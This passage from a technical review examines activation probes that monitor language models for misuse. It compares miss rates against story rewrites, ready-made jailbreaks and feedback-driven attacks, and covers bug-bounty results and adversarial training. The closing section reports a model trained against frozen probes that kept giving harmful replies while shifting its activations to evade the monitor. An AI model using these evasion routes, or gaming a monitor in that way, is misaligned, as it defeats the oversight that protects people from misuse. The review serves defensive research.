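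All these rates depend on the threshold. Suppose a probe's logits are normally distributed for both harmful and harmless prompts, with means of 3 and −1 respectively and a standard deviation of 1.5 each. An attack then lowers every harmful prompt's logit by 0.5.

| Threshold (logit) | False positive rate | Miss rate before the attack | Miss rate after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2% | 5% |
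| 2.5 | 1% | 37% | 50% |

The attack is the same in both rows, but the probe loses about 3 points at the loose threshold and 13 at the strict one. This may partly explain why typos did so much more damage in *Latent Undertow*, which used a strict threshold, than single tokens did in the control by Li and colleagues. A researcher who tests vectors at one threshold and tokens at another could therefore produce almost any ranking. The tester should fix the threshold on harmless prompts before any attack begins and use it in every arm.

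A false positive rate also means little unless the researcher names the harmless prompts used to measure it. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe never fired on two standard sets of test questions, but it flagged 21% of the prompts in OR-Bench-hard, a collection of acceptable requests that models tend to refuse. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) finds that injection probes respond partly to a message's position, length and formatting. If a tester sets the threshold on short, plain questions, the probe may also flag long harmless conversations. If the service accepts prompt embeddings, the harmless set should also include soft prompts like those honest customers send.

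### Which combinations researchers have tested

The experiment forms a grid, with input type in the rows and attacker access in the columns. The cells list the studies that have measured something close to each combination, though with different probes and goals.

| Input | No feedback from the probe | The probe's decision or score | Weights of model and probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | None known | None known | Bailey and colleagues |
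| Tokens | Li and colleagues, as a control | None known | Bailey and colleagues; Rahman and Alouani; Wen and colleagues; Bosco and Srinivasan; Qin and colleagues |
| Readable text | *Latent Undertow*, for typos; Wen and colleagues, for fixed disguises | *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) | Qin and colleagues |

The tests of Gemini's probes by Kramár and colleagues also belong in the bottom row. Most of the evidence on tokens is in the right-hand column, where the attacker knows everything, while a typical customer is in the left or middle column. The two empty cells for vectors are also realistic, because a customer of a server that accepts prompt embeddings may see only whether the server blocks a request, or may get no signal at all.

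A useful comparison doesn't need all nine cells. Testing vectors, tokens and readable text against the same probe, all with full access to the weights, would isolate the effect of the input. Testing readable text at all three levels of access would isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. The two series share a cell, so together they need five arms. They would not show whether the two effects reinforce each other, for example whether losing access to the weights hurts a token attacker more than a vector attacker. Testing that would require some of the other four cells.

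The test also has to be large enough. Fifty inputs per arm can be enough to distinguish a 24% success rate from zero. Distinguishing 10% from 5% takes about 430 inputs per arm at the usual statistical standards, or fewer if every arm uses the same requests and the tester compares the results request by request. The harmless set has to be larger still. Wen and colleagues used 100 harmless questions, so their 5% false positive rate corresponds to about five false alarms. At the 0.1% rate that a deployed system might need, 10,000 harmless prompts would produce only about ten false alarms for setting the threshold.

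## How deployed probes hold up against readable text

In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published tests of their probes against people and programs that could send only text, and the results seem to disagree. One of Google DeepMind's best probes missed 42% of harmful requests after a language model had rewritten them as stories. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking an Anthropic system built around a probe and found one serious weakness.

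### A probe for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for a probe to identify because professionals testing an employer's network ask many of the same questions as intruders.

The small training set had 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations in which an attack emerges over several turns. It had no very long prompts, stories or jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards. The test set covered all of these, along with several kinds of harmless prompts, and shared no prompts with the training set.

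The researchers chose each probe's threshold on a third set of only short plain attacks and ordinary harmless prompts, so the stories and jailbreaks did not affect it. They counted one percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts as heavily as ten points of misses.

The probe they selected for further study first passes each activation through a small neural network. It then looks at every window of ten neighbouring tokens and computes a weighted average,

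s_t = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j,

where v_j is the score of token j, a_j is a learned measure of how much that token matters, and both sums run over the ten tokens that end at position t. Ten sets of weights do this in parallel. The final score comes from the highest-scoring window, so a short harmful passage can trigger the probe even in a very long prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the stories by rewriting each short attack request as a narrative that naturally included it. Rewriting can accidentally remove the harm, in which case a probe is right not to flag the story. The researchers therefore compared the reply to each story with an unguarded model's reply to the original request, as described earlier. A story that had lost the harmful request would get a reply too mild to count as a successful attack.

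### Stories and ready-made jailbreaks

The table gives results for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read the prompts as text and judged them by written instructions. The hard conversations are harmless discussions of security that resemble the start of an attack.

| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Ready-made jailbreaks missed | Stories missed | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Hard conversations flagged |
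|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 11.48% |
| Mean linear probe | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 8.20% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 1.01% | 75.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 19.67% |

The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 stories (42%), about five times its miss rate on plain attacks. The margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same miss rate as the probe on plain attacks but missed half as many stories. Rewriting attacks as stories still more than doubled its miss rate, so part of the problem affects any monitor, whether it reads activations or text.

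The ready-made jailbreaks are fixed changes to a prompt, such as an added suffix. The researchers took them from public sources and applied them to the plain attacks. Nobody had tuned them to these probes. The selected probe missed fewer of the jailbroken attacks than of the plain ones, which seems odd at first, since jailbreaks are meant to hide something.

The probe's design probably explains much of this. Text added after a request can't change the activations inside it, because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The windows inside the request therefore keep their scores, and the highest score can't fall. The mean probe lacks this protection because any added harmless text dilutes its score. The disguises themselves may also look suspicious.

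Rewriting a request as a story replaces its wording, so the original high-scoring windows no longer exist. Tests that only add text to a request or shift its embeddings slightly provide little evidence about how probes handle such rewrites.

Probes can also do better than the selected probe's 42% miss rate. The researchers tested a version that changed only the last step, so that each set of weights contributed its own highest-scoring token. It missed 22.97% of the stories, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and flagged 0.5% of ordinary coding prompts. They preferred the selected probe because this version's results varied much more between training runs. A probe designed by an automated search missed 27.61%.

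### Distribution shift

No one searched for stories that would fool the selected probe specifically. Most of the misses probably come from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a classifier was trained on and those it receives in use. The selected probe learned to separate short, direct requests for attacks from ordinary prompts. It could have used any feature that distinguished the two groups, including a blunt, technical tone that a story may lack.

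A probe that weighted all the tokens of a prompt together, without windows, missed 87.88% of attacks hidden in long code when trained only on short prompts, and 1.34% when trained on long prompts as well. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, and the researchers got most of the improvement without it by changing the probe's design. The selected probe missed 3.03% with no long prompts in its training data.

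Neither remedy helped nearly as much with stories. The probe trained on long prompts still missed 35.50% of them, compared with 43.39% for the version trained without long prompts. The selected probe also missed 26.25% of attacks that emerged over several turns of conversation, perhaps because it was trained on only 41 such examples.

Adding stories to the training set would probably reduce the misses on similar stories. But a person can present a request in many other ways, and a developer has to think of each one or collect it after someone has used it. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

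### The price of a low miss rate

The moving-average linear probe missed only 14.15% of the harmful stories, a third as many as the selected probe and fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it flagged harmless talk about security almost as often (75%) as harmful stories (86%), so it mostly responds to the subject of the text, not to whether it is harmful.

This probe flagged only about 1% of ordinary coding prompts, so a developer who tested it on those alone would have thought it fairly safe. Length is one reason for the difference. The researchers had set the threshold on short prompts, and a long conversation gives the moving average more chances to cross it. If each passage had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, independently of the others, a conversation of 100 passages would cross it at least once 63% of the time.

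The percentages for the hard conversations are all consistent with a set of just 61, of which the moving-average probe flagged 46 and the selected probe flagged 7. A set that small would make the exact rate uncertain, but the difference between the probes is far too large to be chance.

A probe's error rates depend as much on its threshold as on its design. Kramár and colleagues report results from an earlier version of their scoring rule, which gave misses only a fifth of the weight. Under that rule, the selected design flagged 0.21% of ordinary coding prompts instead of 0.7%, and 1.64% of hard conversations instead of 11.48%, but it missed 69.61% of the stories instead of 42.46%. A company that can tolerate very few false alarms may have a probe that misses most rewritten requests, even though it misses only 16.71% of plain attacks.

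A cascade eases this choice by using both monitors. Kramár and colleagues used the selected probe's scores for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. It can't help when the probe confidently gives a story a low score, because the cascade never sends that prompt to Gemini.

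### Second attempts and feedback

A miss rate describes one attempt, but an attacker can try again. Kramár and colleagues tested whether a language model would disguise attacks better if it learned from its failures. They took 100 attack requests and ran the attacking model 20 times on each, with up to ten turns per run. After every turn, the attacking model received feedback on whether its prompt had passed the monitor and whether the reply was harmful.

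For comparison, they calculated how often ten fresh first attempts would succeed. If M of N runs succeed on the first turn, the chance that at least one of T independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − M/N)^T.

Fresh attempts did better than the model's step-by-step revisions at every number of turns above one. Showing the model successful and failed prompts from other runs helped a little, but not enough to justify the extra resources. The researchers therefore used single rewrites for their main results. They also used an automated search to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised the first-attempt success rate from 20% to 26%. Success here meant both passing the monitor and getting a harmful reply.

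By the same formula, a modest success rate can be serious if an attacker can retry. If 5 of 20 first attempts at one request succeed, ten fresh attempts have a 94% chance of at least one success. But an average success rate of 26% across requests doesn't imply this for each request. If about a quarter of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, retrying would gain nothing.

Feedback can help attackers far more under other conditions. Blandfort and Graham report in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* that a prompted GPT-5 with feedback raised the miss rate of a probe for high-stakes conversations from 8% to about 64%. One likely reason for the difference is that the model in the Gemini tests had to preserve a given request well enough to get a harmful answer to it, while an attacker who can write about anything in the category the probe should detect can look for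 the topics the probe handles worst.

### How Anthropic trained its probe

The probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Anthropic is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It monitors the model's reply as well as the prompt and updates its score as the model writes. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Standard training would therefore train the probe to score those paragraphs as harmful too.

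In the first of two changes to the training, the researchers smoothed the logits by averaging them over the last 16 tokens, so that a single alarming word has little effect. In use, the probe replaces this average with a moving average because it requires storing only one number.

Second, they gave each position in the exchange a weight in the training loss,

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the smoothed logit at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high logits. They used τ = 1.

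Suppose an exchange has three positions with smoothed logits of −3, −3 and 3. The third position gets 99.5% of the weight and the other two about 0.25% each. If the exchange is harmful, calling its beginning harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. If the exchange is harmless, the false alarm at the end counts almost in full, and the loss is about 3.03, compared with 1.05 if all three positions counted equally. This weighting suits a monitor that can stop a reply at any moment, because one false alarm is enough to spoil a harmless answer.

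Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe by itself on about 7,000 exchanges that people had written in earlier attempts to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, excluding anyone whose exchanges had served as training data. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small language model trained as a classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the language-model classifiers did. Removing the smoothing or the weighting from this all-layer probe made it worse.

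These exchanges predated the new probe, so nobody had adapted them to it. The result is closest to the selected Gemini probe's 2.41% miss rate on ready-made jailbreaks. The two companies' probes performed about equally well on disguised requests that weren't designed to evade them.

### The complete system

Anthropic's production system, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

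final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final logit is −0.7, because the classifier's score outweighs the probe's moderately high one. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Two language-model classifiers agree more closely with each other than with the probe, so adding a second classifier helps less than adding the probe.

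In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. About one in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent on would therefore have led to a refusal.

Anthropic also describes the probe as harder to fool than other safeguards, arguing that an attacker can trick a model's final output more easily than manipulate its internal representations. The tests only partly support this. The probe did well on old attacks, but the Gemini stories got past a probe without anyone deliberately manipulating activations. An attacker doesn't need precise control of a model's internal state if an ordinary change of style moves it into a region that the probe's training didn't cover.

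### What 198,000 attempts measured

Anthropic invited people to attack the complete system and offered up to $35,000 for success. Participants tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. A method that worked on all eight would have been a universal jailbreak.

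Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain this emphasis in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced the company's earlier system. A person without scientific training would need help with many steps of a weapons project and could not easily recognise a wrong answer. A single answer obtained by luck would therefore help little, while a method that works reliably on almost any question would in effect remove the safeguards.

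Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. The participants found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares these results with those for the company's earlier designs. The exchange classifier is a single language model that reads the prompt and the reply together, and the two-stage system puts a smaller language model in front of it.

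| System | Includes a probe | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system with separate prompt and reply classifiers | No | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | No | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system | No | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | Yes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The production system's rate of discovered vulnerabilities is less than a third of the earlier system's, but it is based on a single discovery. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none if discoveries occurred at random. At the rate for the two-stage system, which has no probe, the average would be 1.7 and the chance of one or none almost a half. The figures are consistent with the production system being the strongest, but they aren't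 enough to establish that the probe made it stronger.

The tests differed in other ways. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions and the grading criteria, and changed the rewards to favour methods that worked on more questions. The systems also protected different versions of Claude. Some of these changes should have made participants more effective, but lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged them from reporting methods that worked on only some questions.

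The attempts also don't correspond to complete attacks. They averaged one every 32 seconds, which suggests that participants used scripts or sent many quick variations. An attempt might be a first idea that nobody expected to work. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts therefore doesn't mean that a finished attack has a one in 198,000 chance of success. The 30 hours may be more informative because they indicate how much work was involved, but they describe only one person or team.

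More skilled attackers may do better than bounty hunters. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention that the bounty program found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't report a similar success against the production system.

All of these results are for the whole system between a customer and a harmful answer, including Claude's own refusals, the probe, the second classifier and the software that connects them. In Sharma, Tong and colleagues' tests, an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a software error that a better probe would not have fixed. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

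### Why the two companies' results differ

The Gemini figure of 42% is the share of rewritten requests that a probe failed to flag. Anthropic's figure of one in 198,000 is a count of methods that defeated a whole system on most of eight questions. These figures measure different things, so they would be far apart even if the probes were identical.

A method of disguise is much less likely to succeed if it must work on most questions rather than one. If it gets each question past a probe with a probability of 42.46%, independently of the others, it would work on at least six of eight questions 6.7% of the time and on all eight 0.1% of the time. The true figures would probably be higher because real questions are related, but the attacker also needs detailed answers, which would lower them.

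The cascade accounts for another part of the gap. In Anthropic's system, an attacker who gets past the probe's prompt check still has to keep the probe's score low while the model writes its answer. The attacker can disguise the question as a story, but a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form. Kramár and colleagues tested only the prompt. Anthropic's probe could also flag more readily because its flags led to a second check. It flagged 5.5% of real traffic, while the selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts.

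The subjects also differ, since few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, while many programmers have good reasons to ask how an attack on a website works. Anthropic treats penetration testing and exploit development as activities that serve both attackers and professionals, and points out that often only the user's authorisation separates the two. A probe can't determine from a prompt whether the user is authorised, so the correct label may be debatable for some of the misses and false alarms in the Gemini tests. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that their data contains labelling errors.

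Anthropic's participants had more feedback than the attacker in the Gemini tests. They could try a prompt, see the system's response and revise it for days, while the Gemini stories were single rewrites, written without any response from the probe. The Gemini attacker still got past the monitor more often, which suggests that the extra layers, narrower subject and stricter definition of success in Anthropic's test outweighed the advantage of feedback. Neither company varied these factors one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed. Testing Anthropic's probe alone on stories would help, as would running the Gemini probe in a complete system against paid attackers.

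### Later systems in 2026

OpenAI has since adopted the same general approach, adding activation classifiers for sensitive subjects to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two of its 2026 models. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, these classifiers can pause a reply while the model is writing it and pass it to a separate reasoning model, which determines whether the reply may continue. This is again a cascade that checks the answer as well as the question.

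The company says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, and admits that they can inconvenience harmless users. This figure doesn't measure the share of attacks missed, and the increase could come from better recognition of attacks or from a lower threshold for blocking. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At that scale, the hours that human attackers need may become a poor measure of safety, since a well-funded attacker could also automate the search.

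Anthropic extended its probes to cyberattacks. *Section 3*, which summarizes part of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists probe classifiers as the main way to monitor that model for misuse. The later Claude Fable 5 also has classifiers for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's announcements describe them only as smaller AI systems, so some of the results below may not be about probes.

SC Media reports that a public bounty program for Fable 5 brought in about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal one. In automated tests, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The attacking program had up to 400 turns and could go back a step whenever the system blocked it, which gave it more feedback than the Gemini stories involved. Most of the tasks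 were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen attacks succeed on realistic ones.

Soon after Fable 5's release in June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic considers the original bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Still, as in the Gemini tests, training could stop almost all uses of a disguise once the developer knew about it, but it left other customers somewhat worse off.

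Fable 5's safeguards had an unusually wide safety margin, deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that shortly after Fable 5's release, the system handed the question "What is protein?" to a less capable model. According to Anthropic, the next version, Fable 5.1, allows some searches for vulnerabilities that Fable 5 blocked. The strong results against attackers may therefore come partly from accepting false alarms that the company would rather avoid.

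Bounty programs also measure only what participants try to do. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes another layer of monitoring at Anthropic, in which Claude receives a short instruction after each reply to assess the safety of the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Since June, this layer has uncovered large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed. Those methods may include probes, separate classifiers or both, so the finding doesn't give a miss rate for any of them. It does show that a system can withstand a long search for universal jailbreaks while customers misuse the model in ways that its monitors don't detect.

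## Whether embedding-space tests and training protect against text attacks

A developer whose service accepts only text might still use embedding-space attacks as a quick test or to generate hard examples for adversarial training. Researchers have studied both uses mainly on models' refusals and have much less evidence about probes.

### Predicting text attacks from vector attacks

Beyer and colleagues tested 33 open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on 300 harmful requests. They used six text and token attacks and made more than 7 million attempts. They counted a request as broken if any prompt for it got an answer that two separate classifiers both labeled harmful. At the speeds given earlier, testing one model this way takes about six days on one processor, compared with 25 minutes for an embedding-space attack.

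They then checked how well three quicker tests predicted the result: an embedding-space attack; plain prompting, which sends the harmful request unchanged; and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

A developer who wants to estimate how often text attacks will succeed needs a quick test with a high linear correlation, meaning that its results and those of the text attacks lie close to a straight line. A high rank correlation, meaning that the test puts models in the right order, is enough to tell which of two models is safer. The embedding-space attack achieved a linear correlation of 0.87, while plain prompting achieved a rank correlation of 0.94 but only a small linear correlation. The paper's abstract reports these two figures for both tests together, so a reader could easily credit the embedding-space attack with both. The remaining rank correlations,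 0.90 and 0.79, belong to the embedding-space attack and prefilling. The 0.90 is probably the embedding-space attack's, because Beyer and colleagues call prefilling generally inferior.

The paper also reports Kendall's τ, a rank measure that is easier to interpret. If there are no ties, a test with a score of τ orders a share (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models correctly. Plain prompting scored 0.83, which corresponds to about 92% of pairs. The better of the other two tests scored 0.73, or about 87%.

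Plain prompting succeeded less than 5% of the time except on models that almost any attack could break, but it still ranked the models well once there were enough prompts to measure the small differences between them. A model that answers 2% of plain harmful requests has a 36% chance of answering none of 50, in which case it looks perfectly safe. With 300 requests, that chance falls to 0.2%. Beyer and colleagues found that the embedding-space attack ranked models better with fewer than 50 prompts, while plain prompting ranked them better with 50 or more. The embedding-space attack had the higher linear correlation at every number of prompts.

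These correlations probably make all three tests look better than they are. The models ranged from ones that the six attacks almost always broke to ones that resisted most attempts, and models that differ so much are easier to rank than similar candidates for release. Many were also closely related, including several versions of Llama 3 8B that differed only in how long the researchers had trained them to resist attacks.

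### Carrying the result over to probes

These tests did not include any probes. A developer who relies on an embedding-space test of a probe has to assume that probes that better resist vector attacks also better resist text attacks. For refusals, a plausible reason the two kinds of resistance go together is that some companies train their models much more thoroughly to refuse than others do, which helps against every kind of attack.

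Probes may fail against vector attacks and text attacks for different reasons. The Gemini probe's misses on stories probably came mostly from distribution shift, which better training examples could reduce. A vector attack succeeds if the attacker can move the activations far enough against the probe's direction, and adding stories to the training set might do little to prevent that. So a developer could make a probe much better against text attacks without changing its embedding-space result.

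The test also needs to give different results for different probes. If vectors get past every probe nearly every time, as the embedding-space attacks in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* suggest they might, the success rate can't rank the probes. The developer would have to record a finer measure, such as how many steps the search took or how far the vectors had to move.

For probes, the equivalent of plain prompting is the miss rate on undisguised harmful requests. Among the three Gemini probes, a small sample, ranking by this rate gives the right order on stories for two of the three pairs. It fails for the selected probe and the moving-average probe, partly because the moving-average probe flags nearly everything about security. An embedding-space test of probes would be worth running only if it predicted better than this rate, which is easier to measure.

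### Training on the worst input

Adversarial training looks for the input on which a system currently does worst, corrects the system on that input, and repeats. Xhonneux and colleagues write the general aim as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

θ is the system's weights, x is a training example with the correct output y, L is the loss, and T(x) is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to keep that loss low on average over the examples (E).

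If an attacker could shift a linear probe's activations directly, the inner search would have an exact solution. Suppose training penalises a harmful example by max(0, 1 − z), where z is its logit. An attacker who can move the activation a distance ε lowers z by at most ε‖w‖, so the worst-case penalty is max(0, 1 − z + ε‖w‖). In the two-coordinate example, w = (3, 4) has length 5, so with ε = 0.2 a harmful example needs a logit of at least 2, instead of 1, to avoid a penalty. Real attackers choose the model's input, not its activations, so developers have no such formula and must run a search.

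That search made adversarial training of language models very compute-intensive. R2D2, an early method for teaching models to refuse under attack, used GCG to find its attacks. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, each attacked example required 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model. In 2024, they replaced GCG with ten gradient steps on small shifts of the prompt's embeddings, which take ten forward and ten backward passes. This cut the time to update the model on one batch of examples from 1,568 seconds to 3.2. One of their two versions needed 299 times fewer passes than R2D2 for the whole training.

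The inner search looks for a shift that makes a particular harmful reply more likely. The outer step then trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely for the shifted prompt. In the main version, this step also uses ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything.

The shifted embeddings correspond to no text, so it was unclear whether training on them would protect against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it did, on average, for five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. When they ran one version of the training without the attack, the model became no more robust, so the improvement came from the shifts. But PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still often succeeded against two of the models after the main version of the training.

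They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the first to estimate the second. But the correlation comes from very few data points, all from versions of one Gemma model. For a correlation that high, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies there were only four.

### Rewritten requests

*MIXAT* (2025) provides a more detailed picture of what training on small shifts leaves uncovered. It compares that training with three alternatives. One trains on paraphrases of harmful requests, which use 40 strategies of persuasion. Another alternates between paraphrases and shifts. The paper's own method, called mixed training here, combines them in a single example by paraphrasing the request and then searching for the worst shift around the paraphrase:

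N(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

Half of the training batches use these combined examples, and the rest apply shifts to the original request.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. PAIR and the related attack TAP repeatedly revise a request based on the model's answers, and TAP explores several lines of revision at once. The templates are ready-made, human-written texts into which the attacker inserts the request. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one attack worked on it, including two attacks that the table omits. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

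| Training | GCG | Templates | Paraphrases | PAIR | TAP | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.5% | 82.5% | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% | 98% |
| Shifts only | 7.5% | 5% | 30% | 70% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5% | 40% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 15% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Alternating | 20% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Mixed | 22.5% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 40% |
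| Mixed, with some GCG examples | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 5% | 15% | 47.6% |

Training on shifts alone cut the success of GCG from 47.5% to 7.5%, but it did nothing against PAIR or TAP. Training on paraphrases alone greatly reduced the success of PAIR and TAP but left GCG as successful as before. The other three models in the paper showed the same weakness after training on shifts alone, with GCG succeeding at most 12.5% of the time and PAIR at least 42.5%.

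Training on shifts worked better against GCG and the templates, which keep the original request and add text to it, than against PAIR, TAP and the paraphrases, which change its wording. Readability doesn't fully explain the difference, because the templates are readable and the training stopped nearly all of them. Training on small shifts around a request probably teaches a model to recognise that request in unfamiliar surroundings, which doesn't help much once the request is reworded. The Gemini probe had a similar weakness, catching nearly all the ready-made jailbreaks but missing 42% of the stories.

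Even slight rewording can change whether a model refuses a request. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their models, and the one trained with R2D2, tended to refuse commands but accept the same requests as polite questions. This happened with harmless requests too, so the models had partly learned to refuse a style of writing. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to training sets that cover too few of the ways people write. They instead generate many likely prompts with another kind of language model and apply continuous attacks to those, and report substantially better robustness than earlier methods.

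Mixed training did better than alternating training, which used the same two kinds of attack separately. Mixed training also depended on generating new attacks as the model changed. When the researchers instead prepared all the attacks in advance on the untrained model, the share of requests that at least one attack could break rose from 25% to 52.5%.

Mixed training took less time than training on shifts alone because it needed fewer steps. Its remaining weakness was GCG. Adding a small share of GCG examples lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5%, but made training on one processor take almost eight times as long.

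The drop in harmless requests answered was much larger. After mixed training, Llama 3 8B answered only 40% of a set of harmless requests chosen to expose overcautious models, compared with 98% before. Refusing more often may explain some of its robustness, but it can't explain all of it. On another model, Zephyr-7B, mixed training stopped more attacks than training on shifts did, and the model still answered more harmless requests (74% against 50%). However, these comparisons did not set the same false positive rate for both methods, as a probe developer would.

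Measured success rates also depend heavily on how researchers run an attack. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained on shifts and 40% against the version trained with R2D2. *MIXAT* reports 42.5% and 7.5% for the published versions of the same two methods, which reverses the ranking. Both papers used only about 40 requests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. PAIR uses a second language model to write its prompts, so differences in that model or its settings could change the results.

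### Hardening the probe or the monitored model

All the training above changes the monitored model's refusals. To strengthen a probe, a developer can change either the probe or the model it reads.

Changing only the probe is simpler. The developer runs attacked inputs through the frozen model, labels the resulting activations, and trains the probe on them too. This works if harmful and harmless activations remain distinguishable under attack, even if they move. The typos in *Latent Undertow* probably fit this case. They lowered AUROC by only 0.55 percentage points, so most harmful messages still scored higher than most harmless ones. Recall fell much further because harmful messages dropped below the fixed threshold. Harmless messages rose above it less often. Retraining on messages with typos should therefore recover much of the lost recall.

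Retraining the probe can't help if an attacker makes the activations of a harmful request match those of a harmless one at every layer the probe reads. The developer could instead train the model to keep representing harmful requests distinctly under attack. *Training against the monitor*, a September 2026 case study, tested two small Llama models trained this way. At the largest attack budget, probes caught none of the 60 harmful cases tested per model. The study presents this as a failure in that setting, not of the method in general.

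Hardening the model has other drawbacks. It may change the model's answers, and the old probe may no longer fit the new activations. The developer also has to retest the changed model.

### Training a model against updated probes

A developer can also use a probe to make the model itself less harmful. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on two models that readily comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers removed the refusals, and an early Mistral 7B without safeguards. Probes provide the only signal for safe behaviour.

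At each of 50 steps, the model writes replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. A probe on one layer scores every token of every reply, and each token adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + z),

where z is its logit and positive values mean "harmful". A logit of 2 costs 3, a logit of −0.5 costs 0.5, and anything at or below −1 costs nothing. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the average penalty. A second term in the loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to what they were before. The researchers tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 nonlinear ones, in which every probe adds its own penalty.

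The model can reduce the penalty by writing harmless replies, or by writing harmful ones whose activations the probe doesn't flag. With frozen probes, it mostly did the latter. The penalty fell to zero, but the replies remained harmful. The activations of harmful and harmless replies had shifted together to the probe's safe side, but a new probe could still have separated them easily.

The researchers therefore continued training the probes after every change to the model, using the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless example replies. During training, the linear probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, the original direction gives no information about the new one, so a developer's old probe may no longer work after the model is updated.

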